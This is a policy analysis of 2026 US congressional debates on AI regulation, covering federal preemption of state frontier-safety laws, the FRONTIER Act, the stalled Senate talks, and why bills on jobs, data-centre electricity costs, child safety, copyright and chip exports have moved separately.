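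Preemption remains unsettled in the Senate. Cantwell's framework has no legislative text and therefore no preemption clause. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had not published their draft when their talks stalled in September. Their draft would create a federal duty of care, similar to the duty that negligence cases in state courts rest on. If the federal duty replaced the state one and only the government could enforce it, people injured by a model could lose their right to compensation.

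### Four state measures under each design

Four measures show how much the designs differ. Two are existing California laws, SB 53 and AB 2013, and two are hypothetical. The first hypothetical measure would bar companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm, which may force them to retrain the model. The second would bar employers from using software that rejects applicants because of their race or sex.

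| State measure | 2025 moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier safety) | Blocked | Displaced for three years by similar federal duties | Most of it probably displaced; whistleblower rules stay | Stays, alongside any stricter federal duties |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Blocked | Displaced, with no federal equivalent | Stays | Stays |
| Chatbot rule for minors | Blocked | Unclear | Stays | Stays |
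| Hiring-discrimination rule | Blocked if it applies only to AI | Stays | Stays | Stays |

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose a summary of their training data, survives the FRONTIER Act because that bill covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. California requires the summary whatever the data contain, so a developer would have a weak argument that a summary mentioning virology papers falls under the Act because it relates to biological weapons.

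The chatbot rule is the hardest case under the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly easy to preserve, while one that requires changes to training might not be. The outcome could depend on how companies can comply. If a filter that blocks harmful replies is enough, the rule mainly concerns the finished product. If only retraining works, a court might treat the rule as a command to developers, like the pork ban. Bullock has the same doubt about existing chatbot laws, including one in Idaho.

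The FRONTIER Act removes that doubt. It exempts laws protecting minors even when they force a developer to retrain its model, but it exempts laws on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive duties on developers concerning development, training, evaluation or release.

The hiring rule survives the June draft because it applies to employers. But many state AI laws put duties on developers, such as documenting a system before its release. If the state also required the software's developer to test it for bias during development, the June draft would probably have displaced that requirement. The FRONTIER Act would not displace it, because hiring discrimination isn't a catastrophic risk.

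### How much the state frontier laws differ

The three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can follow all of them with one compliance programme. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical", and the main differences are in audits, ownership filings, reporting deadlines and fines.

A developer can obey all three laws despite these differences. A company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in imminent danger, meets all three deadlines. It can publish the same framework everywhere, with a few additions. The Illinois audit applies to the whole company, so the company doesn't have to repeat it for the other two states.

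That could change if more states pass laws. The table assumes that each law adds $2 million a year in legal and administrative costs. It shows the total for Cedar, the hypothetical laboratory whose group earned $22 billion last year, and for a developer just above the states' $500 million threshold.

| Number of states | Total yearly cost | Share of Cedar's revenue | Share of the smaller developer's revenue |
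|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 20 | $40 million | 0.2% | 8% |

Twenty laws would be a serious burden for the smaller company, though the real cost per state would probably fall as states copied each other's laws. Today's three laws are not a serious burden for either company. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, calls these costs "a rounding error" for the well-funded companies that laws like SB 53 cover.

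### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule mostly argue that differing state laws are costly and confusing. The White House has complained of 50 different regulatory regimes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's review of Cantwell's framework, argues that federal law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". It calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", based on experience with other digital technologies. Thierer told Congress that states were importing European-style regulation and might apply it in an even costlier way (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

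These arguments are stronger for state AI laws in general than for frontier laws. A rule on hiring software or training data can affect thousands of companies, many of them small. The FRONTIER Act leaves those rules in place and displaces laws that apply to a handful of companies and already resemble each other, so the compliance savings would be modest. To save companies much more, Congress would have to displace laws on discrimination, privacy or children, and a bill about catastrophic risk contains nothing to replace them.

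A better argument for a national frontier rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California required a change to the model, people in Ohio would get the changed model too, even though they can't vote in California. Catastrophic harm also crosses state borders, so it makes sense for a legislature that represents everyone to decide how much risk to accept. This argument applies best to rules that change a model, but SB 53 and its counterparts mostly require companies to publish and report information.

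State reporting requirements also raise a security concern, because an incident report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. If 20 states required such reports, 20 agencies would hold copies, and some would protect them badly. Congress could address this more narrowly by having developers report once to a secure federal system that gave states access.

### The case for state authority

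California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws within ten months of each other, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier bill. Weinberg argues that Congress has passed no comprehensive technology regulation for a generation, only narrow measures such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former member of Congress, made a similar point about the June draft, telling Roll Call that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. He called preempting their laws a "generational mistake".

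Bullock is less worried about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, and states to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. Preemption could block those laws and leave the country with rules that were good for 2026 but inadequate later. He still accepts preemption if it removes a state duty only where a strong federal duty replaces it, and calls that "a very reasonable compromise".

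Consumer groups also distrust promises of future federal rules. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained that the June draft deferred to federal testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Tech Oversight Project released polls in which 56% of people in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws. The polls are weak evidence of what voters think about a federal replacement, because few people like weakening a safety law and the group was campaigning against the bill.

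The legislators behind the three state laws do not think those laws are enough. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked the frontier labs to negotiate a framework for pacing development, with outside verification. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to move faster than governments. They did not want the agreement to replace "robust actions at the state, federal, and/or international levels", but they took no position on preemption.

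Permanent preemption is also risky because AI changes quickly. Federal rules might be stronger than any state's when they pass but out of date three years later, when states could no longer fill the gaps. The June draft's expiry date would have given states their power back, but it would also have ended the federal duties. Congress could instead make the duties permanent and let only the preemption expire, perhaps after five years. Companies that wanted to keep a single national rule would then have a reason to support updating it.

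## Why jobs, data centres and other subjects may wait

The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to legislate on employment, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots, so they could keep acting if Congress postponed its own laws on those subjects. That makes postponement easier to defend, but it gives little reason to postpone laws on subjects that federal law already controls, such as copyright and exports.

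Supporters of a frontier bill tend to call it a beginning, and few people argue openly that workers or electricity customers should wait. Lori Trahan told an audience in September that her bill should "just be the start", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That remark leaves open which subject should come second, and when. Obernolte argues that oversight should focus on the largest developers and most advanced models, Ripon Advance reported. That is a reason to regulate those companies, but it doesn't explain why a laid-off worker should have to wait.

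Ted Lieu, whose commission rejected the June draft, is the most prominent critic of a limited first law. But he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have their own frontier bill, which would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Lieu evidently doesn't think every AI bill has to cover every subject. The groups behind the June letter took a similar view when they asked Congress to pass the draft's workforce and transparency measures separately.

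Most of these people could therefore accept several bills. They disagree about which ones deserve Congress's limited time and about what states should have to give up in return.

### Jobs

The main reason to postpone a law on AI and jobs is that nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, but hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

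Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because the first is a 42-month total of layoffs and the second is a comparison of employment with a forecast. People laid off from jobs such as graphic design are also unlikely to move into construction.

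The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what companies choose to say. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and one who replaced staff with software may prefer not to mention it. Even an honest company with perfect records would have trouble giving a single number for the layoffs AI caused.

A hypothetical call centre has 1,000 workers who each handle ten calls a day. Demand falls by 20%, and a chatbot takes over 30% of the remaining calls. The centre now needs 560 workers and lays off 440. How many of them lost their jobs to AI?

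- Without the chatbot, the fall in demand would have left 800 jobs. On this view the chatbot cost 240 jobs, or 55% of the layoffs.
- Without the fall in demand, the chatbot would have left 700 jobs. On this view it cost 300, or 68%.

Both calculations are correct. The centre could also shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If a quarter of its staff left each year, it would have about 560 workers after two years, and layoff counts would not include the lost jobs. The people harmed would mostly be applicants who never got an interview.

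Legislators also disagree about remedies. In June Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would take a 50% stake in the major AI companies and give the government seats on their boards, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The fund could pay dividends to the public, as Alaska does with its oil revenue, or support programmes such as Medicare. Trump said that week that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies, so the idea isn't confined to the left.

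Alaska pays each resident around $1,000 a year. Paying the same to about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, so a fund with a half share in the companies would need them to distribute $680 billion in profits annually. Sanders's plan also gives the public a say in how the companies behave, whatever the size of the dividend. But a legislator could want to help displaced workers and still reject government ownership.

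The objection to waiting is that clear evidence may arrive too late. Suppose Congress waited until unemployment had risen sharply, then spent a year studying the problem, a year passing a law and a year setting up a programme. By then, many of the first workers to lose their jobs would have used up their savings. Congress can reasonably postpone choosing a permanent remedy while the effects are this unclear, but the uncertainty is also a reason to start collecting better data now, because it would be hard to reconstruct in 2029 how employers were using AI in 2027.

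### The June draft's workforce title

Apart from funding education, the June draft would have done little for workers beyond collecting data. Its workforce title would have created no benefit for people who lose their jobs to AI. A broad bill can therefore cover jobs and still put off the hardest decision about them.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a section that would have changed the federal law requiring larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers would have had to disclose in the notice when AI was a "substantial factor", describe the AI and how they used it, estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI, and list any retraining they had offered.

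The call centre could honestly put that percentage at either 55 or 68 in its notice. The notice would still be useful, because researchers could learn from it which kinds of software were replacing which kinds of work. But the section would not have covered the call centre if it had simply stopped hiring, nor would it have covered small layoffs and small employers that the notice law doesn't reach.

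Other sections would have covered some of these gaps. Within a year, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have added or improved questions about AI in several national surveys. A pilot programme would have tracked how people move between jobs in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, which might have shown whether former call-centre workers found similar work. AI developers and the businesses that use their products could also have shared anonymised data voluntarily, though a company with embarrassing figures would probably not have done so.

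The draft would also have required yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 such occupations, covering two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would have been a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. If the forecasters judged their uncertainty well, actual employment would fall inside the range about 60% of the time, or for about nine of 15 occupations. If it fell inside for all 15, the ranges would probably be too wide to be useful for planning.

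The Labor Department would have published the forecasts and their accuracy scores in a permanent archive. This is a good design because officials could not forget a bad prediction, but it is slow. A forecast from 2028 would get its first two-year score in 2030 and its eight-year score in 2036. One recession could also push most of the occupations below their ranges together, so a single bad year would be weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. To get some answers sooner, the draft included a prize competition for short-term predictions, held every six months.

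The Labor Department would only have had to study aid for displaced workers, not provide it. It would have had 12 months to examine who should qualify, what help they should get and what it would cost, using the older programme for workers who lost jobs to imports as a precedent. Officials in that programme had to decide whether trade had caused a group's job losses. Officials running an AI version would have to make the same kind of decision about the call centre, where 240 or 300 of the 440 workers might qualify depending on the method. Congress could avoid the problem by helping anyone who loses a job for any reason. That would cost more, but applicants would not have to prove that AI had caused their job loss.

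A separate report would have set out wider options, including changes to unemployment insurance, taxes and benefits that workers could keep when they changed jobs. The sponsors dropped all of this from the FRONTIER Act. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had opposed the June draft's preemption, so keeping the title might not have won its support. Even so, the survey questions and layoff notices were cheap and fairly uncontroversial, and Congress could pass them in a short separate bill without first agreeing on a remedy.

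### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres affect people who never use AI, because a large one can need as much power as a small city. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on new lines and a substation for one site. If it spreads the cost over two million customers, each pays $200 before interest. If the developer cancels the project after the utility has built the equipment, customers may still have to pay for it, even if nobody needs it.

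State commissions mostly decide how utilities divide such costs among their customers. States and local governments also make most decisions about where data centres go and how much water they use. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to propose changes to how they connect very large customers, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). It did not need a new AI law to do this. The best reason to keep data centres out of a frontier bill is that other regulators already have the authority and the expertise.

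The main bill on the subject is the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced on 18 June. *House committee approves data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) described it as the first major bipartisan push in Congress on the energy effects of data centres.

The bill covers new electricity agreements for computing facilities that need at least 100 megawatts at a single site. State regulators, and utilities that no state regulates, would have to consider a standard that makes these customers pay the full extra cost of the equipment built for them, including costs left over after a cancellation. The standard would also require customers to provide financial guarantees before construction. Regulators would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide, but they could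 reject it.

Saunders points out that even a rejection would have some value, because the regulator would have to explain it in writing after hearing evidence. He also found an exemption for places where regulators have held a similar proceeding or the legislature has voted on a comparable standard. That probably excuses many of the utilities with the most data centres. In *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, Howland (2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners likewise said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, called the bill a useful expression of support but expected its direct effect to be limited.

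The bill still moved quickly. A House committee approved it 52–0 on 21 July. The committee also narrowed it to facilities used mainly for computing and data storage, after which the steel industry's trade group dropped its objections. The full House passed it 417–3 on 16 September.

It then failed in the Senate on 30 September, when a 57–43 vote to take it up fell three short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats joined the Republicans in favour. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law requiring data centres to pay their costs, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Majority Leader John Thune said Democrats were only trying to deny Republicans a win before an election.

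Both explanations are plausible. Democrats had a stricter alternative from Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, which would have FERC require large customers to pay for the grid upgrades they need. But the weaker bill's Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race, and Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that Democrats knew a legislative victory could help him.

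Heinrich's bill also shows a weakness in leaving the subject to states. Electricity grids cross state borders, so customers in one state can end up paying for transmission lines that serve data centres in another, and their own state's regulator can do little about it. This is a good argument for a federal electricity law. But a data centre raises electricity costs by the same amount whether or not it trains a dangerous model, so the argument has no bearing on whether a frontier developer should test its models for help with biological weapons.

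### Child safety, copyright and chip exports

Waiting is hardest to defend on child safety, because the harm is already happening and a family can't undo it. The practical argument for a separate bill is that frontier rules would cover the wrong companies. A start-up could build a companion chatbot for teenagers on a small model and have no duties under a law that covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

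Congress has been working on the subject separately. The GUARD Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require companies to check users' ages and bar them from offering AI companions to minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0. The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, would require "family accounts" for children under 13, with parental consent and strict safety settings by default, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. It would also limit manipulative features, ban targeted advertising to minors and have federal agencies study how chatbots affect children's mental health.

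There is wide agreement that children need protection, but less on whether to ban a product or let parents control it. Any law also has to survive a First Amendment challenge, which many state laws on children's online safety have faced. Committee staff told Axios that avoiding such a challenge was one of their goals. Age checks can require adults to prove who they are before they talk to a chatbot, so the wording needs care. Attaching either bill to a frontier statute would add a constitutional dispute about speech to the dispute about dangerous models, without making the children's rules easier to write.

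Copyright may wait because courts are still working out how existing law applies to AI training. In June 2025, one federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, meaning it did not need permission, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta the same week, but warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases because it could damage the market for the original works. Congress could write a better rule once higher courts have settled some of these questions.

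Writers and musicians have good reason to dislike that advice. Companies keep training models while the appeals go on, and a court can award damages but can't set up a national licensing system. States can't step in either, because federal copyright law displaces most state rules on copying. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, but the state can't require them to pay for it. Postponing copyright is therefore worse than postponing a subject on which states can act. A frontier bill would still be a poor place for it, because a small company that copies a novelist's books does the same harm as a large one.

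Chip exports are the subject closest to frontier safety, since access to advanced chips determines who can train the most capable models. Congress can address them separately in the large defence bill it passes every year. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of that bill with the GAIN AI Act attached, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators left the Act out of the final law that December. Members of Congress can try again each year whether or not a frontier statute passes, and the Commerce Department can tighten export rules in the meantime under existing law.

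### Which bills have moved first

Supporters of a frontier-first law are describing the order they would like. So far Congress has done nearly the reverse.

| Measure | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images published without consent | Became law in May 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Chip exports | Passed the Senate in a defence bill in October 2025; left out of the final law |
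| GUARD Act | Children and AI companions | Approved 22–0 by a Senate committee |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity costs | Passed the House 417–3; blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier safety | Introduced in July 2026; no committee vote |

By late September, the electricity bill was the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 17 September, Saxena published a count of 11 AI bills, none of which had reached the House floor. That count must have left out the electricity bill, which the House had passed the day before.

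Congress had already done some work on frontier safety. Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a related bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, and their more recent talks built on it. But in mid-September no frontier bill had what Roll Call called a critical mass of support. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, didn't expect a vote, and Trump was calling the danger a "hoax".

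Saunders has a good explanation for the difference. People can see why their power bills matter to them without taking a side on superintelligence, and they already have a utility and a regulator to complain to. The two lead sponsors of the electricity legislation were also among the most vulnerable members of the House, which gave each party's leaders a reason to schedule the vote.

The House passed the bill easily, but that doesn't prove that data centres are easy to regulate. The bill only asked states to consider a standard that many had already considered, and the parties split as soon as Democrats asked for a mandatory one. A frontier bill that only asked companies to consider publishing a safety framework might also pass the House easily.

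### What voters worry about

Public opinion gives legislators a reason to act on data centres. In late August 2026 the University of Massachusetts at Amherst surveyed 1,000 people and found that 65% would oppose an AI data centre in their community, as Roll Call reported. The figure was 76% among Democrats, 71% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

The overall figure is clear enough, but the Republican figure is less certain than the others. If about 300 of the 1,000 respondents were Republicans, its margin of error would be nearly six points, so the true share of Republicans may not have been a majority. The Associated Press reported similar views nationally. About six in ten Americans favoured limiting new data centres, and a majority were extremely or very concerned about the effect on electricity prices or local water supplies. The article doesn't give the sample size or question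 wording.

None of these figures shows which AI problems people consider most important. Someone who opposes a data centre down the road may still think biological weapons are a more important subject for Congress, or may never have thought about AI and weapons. The phrase "in your local community" also makes people think about noise, traffic and land as well as electricity, and many people who support building something nationally would still oppose it next door. Pollsters could find out the public's order of priority by asking people to choose the one AI problem Congress should address first, from a list that included jobs, children, electricity costs and catastrophic misuse.

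The Associated Press described data centres as a top campaign issue, particularly in Ohio. But Smith (2026) found in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI in general was rarely the headline issue. Both can be true, because data centres are concentrated in certain places and a Senate race in one of them can attract national attention.

Even a good ranking would only partly answer what to do first. Voters know far more than legislators about their own bills and children, but they have no experience of an AI-assisted pandemic, which a frontier law is meant to prevent. Low public concern would be a reason to doubt that such a law will pass, but only a weak reason to think it unnecessary.

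### What waiting could cost

Critics of deferral argue that people suffering now should not have to wait for Congress to deal with a disaster that may never happen. They also say that Congress passes major technology laws so rarely that the first AI law could be the last for years.

The first complaint is strongest when a law also stops states from acting, and the FRONTIER Act would not stop them from acting on these subjects. People in a state whose legislature has no interest in doing so would still lack protection, but they would be no worse off than they are today.

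The second complaint is partly about time. The Senate can debate only a limited number of bills, and the House cancelled nearly two weeks of votes in September so that members could campaign. A frontier bill that took up two weeks of Senate debate would leave less time for a bill on children.

Keeping the first bill narrow also preserves legislators' bargaining power. AI companies want relief from state laws, and legislators who want rules on privacy, children or discrimination can ask for those rules in exchange. If Congress grants broad relief in the first bill, the companies will have much less reason to accept a second. The June draft's broad preemption carried this risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that wanted relief from California's training-data law or a future state law on chatbots would still have to ask Congress for it, so supporters of other AI rules could still bargain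 for them.

The usual reply is that Congress can work on several bills at once. In 2026 that was true of the early stages. A House committee approved the electricity bill two days before six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, and neither bill hindered the other. Sanders planned his ownership fund separately from his ban on superintelligence. Lieu and Obernolte disagreed about the June draft but jointly sponsored another bill to put many of a 2024 House task force's AI recommendations into law.

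The reply is weaker for the later stages, because none of these bills has yet passed the Senate and been signed by the president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the new Congress will still have to get its AI bills past an administration that favours light regulation. A mandatory version of the electricity bill, for example, would face a president who has so far preferred a voluntary pledge.

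Congress could make a promise to address jobs later more believable by setting dates. It could require the Labor Department to deliver the study of aid for displaced workers within a year, and could schedule a hearing on the results. A deadline would not force Congress to pass a law, and Congress ignores many reports. But members who had promised to deal with jobs next would at least have a proposal in front of them, and voters would know when to ask about it.

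## Whether a narrow bill is easier to pass

Narrowing a bill makes it easier to pass if opponents mainly object to the subjects that are removed. In 2026, some objections to frontier legislation were about such subjects, but the ones that delayed it longest were not. The senators who came closest to a deal were negotiating over catastrophic risk alone, and they still could not agree.

### Fewer committees or more votes

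Each extra subject in a bill can add another House committee that has to consider it. Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists copyright and patents under the Judiciary Committee, so a frontier bill with a copyright section would also have to go there. The June draft of the Great American AI Act dealt with schools, layoffs, criminal penalties, cybersecurity and agreements with foreign governments, and would probably have gone to about six committees. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

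Suppose each committee has an 80% chance of finishing with a bill before the Congress ends, and the committees act independently. A bill that needs two committees has a 64% chance of clearing them all, and one that needs six has a 26% chance. The real difference is smaller, because a Speaker who wants a bill can press every committee at once. Under the FRONTIER Act's referral, the Speaker can also decide how long the bill stays with the committees. Needing fewer committees therefore helps a bill most when the leadership neither strongly supports nor strongly opposes it.

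A narrower bill should also face fewer opponents. In June, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that politics had repeatedly kept Congress from passing comprehensive AI rules. The draft bill it described put its main duties on frontier developers and left out most companies that only use AI. A hospital or bank with no duties under a bill has little reason to lobby against it.

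But the draft also drew opposition unrelated to AI. It would have renewed the law on sharing information about cyber threats, and Roll Call reported that this renewal was already stalled. In 2025 Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, had blocked attempts to pass a ten-year extension. The sponsors removed that obstacle when they cut the cybersecurity title in July.

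The case for a broad bill is that members of Congress need something to vote for, but whether a broader bill does better depends on what the sponsors add. Suppose 54 senators support a frontier bill, six short of the 60 needed to end debate. Adding money for job training wins eight senators and loses three, which brings support to 59. Adding grants for rural power lines wins four more and loses one, which brings it to 62. If the sponsors then add a copyright rule that wins two and loses nine, support falls to 55.

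In *Hitching a Ride* (2001), Glen Krutz argued that congressional leaders build omnibus bills, which combine many subjects, around a core with wide support, then attach measures that might fail alone. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson found in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) that more Senate bills became law by having their contents included in House laws than by passing on their own.

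That finding is a good reason not to assume a narrow bill has failed because it never got its own vote. It is weaker evidence that packages help controversial measures pass. Many hitchhikers may be minor, unopposed provisions whose sponsors use a larger bill because the Senate has no time to debate them separately.

### What Congress has passed before

Congress last passed several big bipartisan laws in 2021 and 2022, as Solender (2026) noted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. His examples are a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. The first two were large packages, and even the gun law included money for mental health and school safety. All three got more than 60 votes in the Senate.

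These laws give only limited support to the case for packages. Sponsors of a spending bill can give every state a bridge or a research centre, but a frontier law spends very little and so has little to offer individual states. Solender's explanation is that Congress cooperates after crises, in this case the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. If so, an AI disaster, which a frontier bill is meant to prevent, might do more to help the bill pass than any change in its length.

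Congress has also tried a broad approach to AI. In 2023 and 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators spent almost a year on a list of policy recommendations. They held eight forums for the whole Senate, according to Fortune (2024), and then left the committees to work out what was possible. No comprehensive law followed, but the recommendations were not a bill, so the Senate never voted on the whole list.

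Narrow AI bills have gone further than broad ones, although their subjects were easier. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in 2025. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 (Steptoe, 2026). But AI companies had little reason to fight either bill, and almost nobody defends the conduct the bills target. Their progress shows that Congress can pass a short AI bill when few people oppose it, but a frontier bill faces more opposition.

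### The Senate talks

The most serious attempt at a narrow frontier law in 2026 came from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have covered only the most advanced models, imposed a duty of care and let the government block unsafe releases. No one has reported that it had a section on jobs, energy or children.

The talks became urgent in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the industry was rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. Sources told Gold that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection".

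That optimism lasted about a day. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that there was a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. She was not one of the negotiators, but Republicans held only 53 Senate seats and needed at least seven Democratic votes, and opposition from a senior colleague could easily persuade some Democrats to vote no.

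The calendar made the bill harder to pass. The House planned to meet for only one week before the 3 November election and the Senate for three, according to Rozen. By 15 September Thune was wondering aloud whether the bill would get "any traction". Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the committee could consider a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

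The senators seem to have kept trying. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, apparently from late October, summarised a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl that the three had been close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The company reportedly wanted to require developers to publish information about their models' risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it).

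Anthropic's first demand would have made the bill stricter, but its second would have weakened it. In June the company had proposed letting an agency block a dangerous model, possibly only through a court, so it may have objected only to a standing power to do so. The timing was awkward for Anthropic. On 20 October, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive over its own draft legislation.

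The account comes from unnamed sources and warrants caution. The senators could have introduced their bill without Anthropic's approval. They may have wanted the company's support to win over colleagues, or someone involved may have found it convenient to blame the company for a disagreement among the senators.

### What the negotiators disagreed about

None of the senators has published a list of the disputed points, but the reporting identifies four:

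- **Testing.** Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and the negotiators had not announced who would do the work.
- **The power to block a model.** In September the negotiators had not settled how strong it should be.
- **Preemption.** The draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Cantwell opposed that if the federal standard was too weak.
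- **Disclosure.** Anthropic wanted more of it to be public.

These are all disputes about how to regulate frontier models, so the senators could not have settled them by removing other subjects from the bill. A broader bill might have helped. For example, Cantwell might have accepted weaker testing in exchange for something else she wanted, but a single-subject bill gave Cruz little else to offer.

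Removing subjects from a bill also does not reduce opposition from the companies it still covers. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who bears the costs and who receives the benefits. When a few companies bear the cost and the benefit is spread over everyone, the companies have a strong reason to organise and the public has a weak one. A frontier law closely fits this description. If a rule costs each of five companies $100 million a year and is worth $5 a year to each of 340 million people, its benefits are more than three times its costs. The companies will still lobby harder than the public, because each has $100 million at stake and each person has only $5.

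Wilson also thought such laws could pass when a scandal or a determined politician got the public's attention. Coxon's resignation drew that attention for a few weeks. The companies are also less united against such laws than the theory assumes, since both OpenAI and Anthropic want some kind of federal law. They disagree with legislators and with each other about its terms.

### House bills and the leaders who control the floor

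The FRONTIER Act was referred to fewer committees, but it had not received a committee vote by September, and there has been no sign of one since. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their bill for an Energy Department testing programme, which was then almost a year old. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in the letter, which Solender obtained.

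On 16 September ten House members, only three of them Republicans, asked their leaders for urgent action. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, lists Jay Obernolte among the signatories, along with Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two of the Democrats who had rejected his June draft within hours. The ten wrote that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" and that more were ready for committees to consider.

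The letter united people who had disagreed in June partly because it did not ask them to choose a bill. By then Obernolte and Trahan had the FRONTIER Act, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a "kill switch" bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal had a third. Suhas Subramanyam, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and the South Carolina Republican Russell Fry were founding a caucus that planned to start work on another federal framework. Two narrow bills can both pass without much trouble if they cover different subjects, but bills on the same subject compete for the same supporters, and leaders who want to do nothing can say that Congress has not settled on one.

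House Speaker Mike Johnson, who preferred self-regulation, indicated that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, though this was not a promise to pass her bill.

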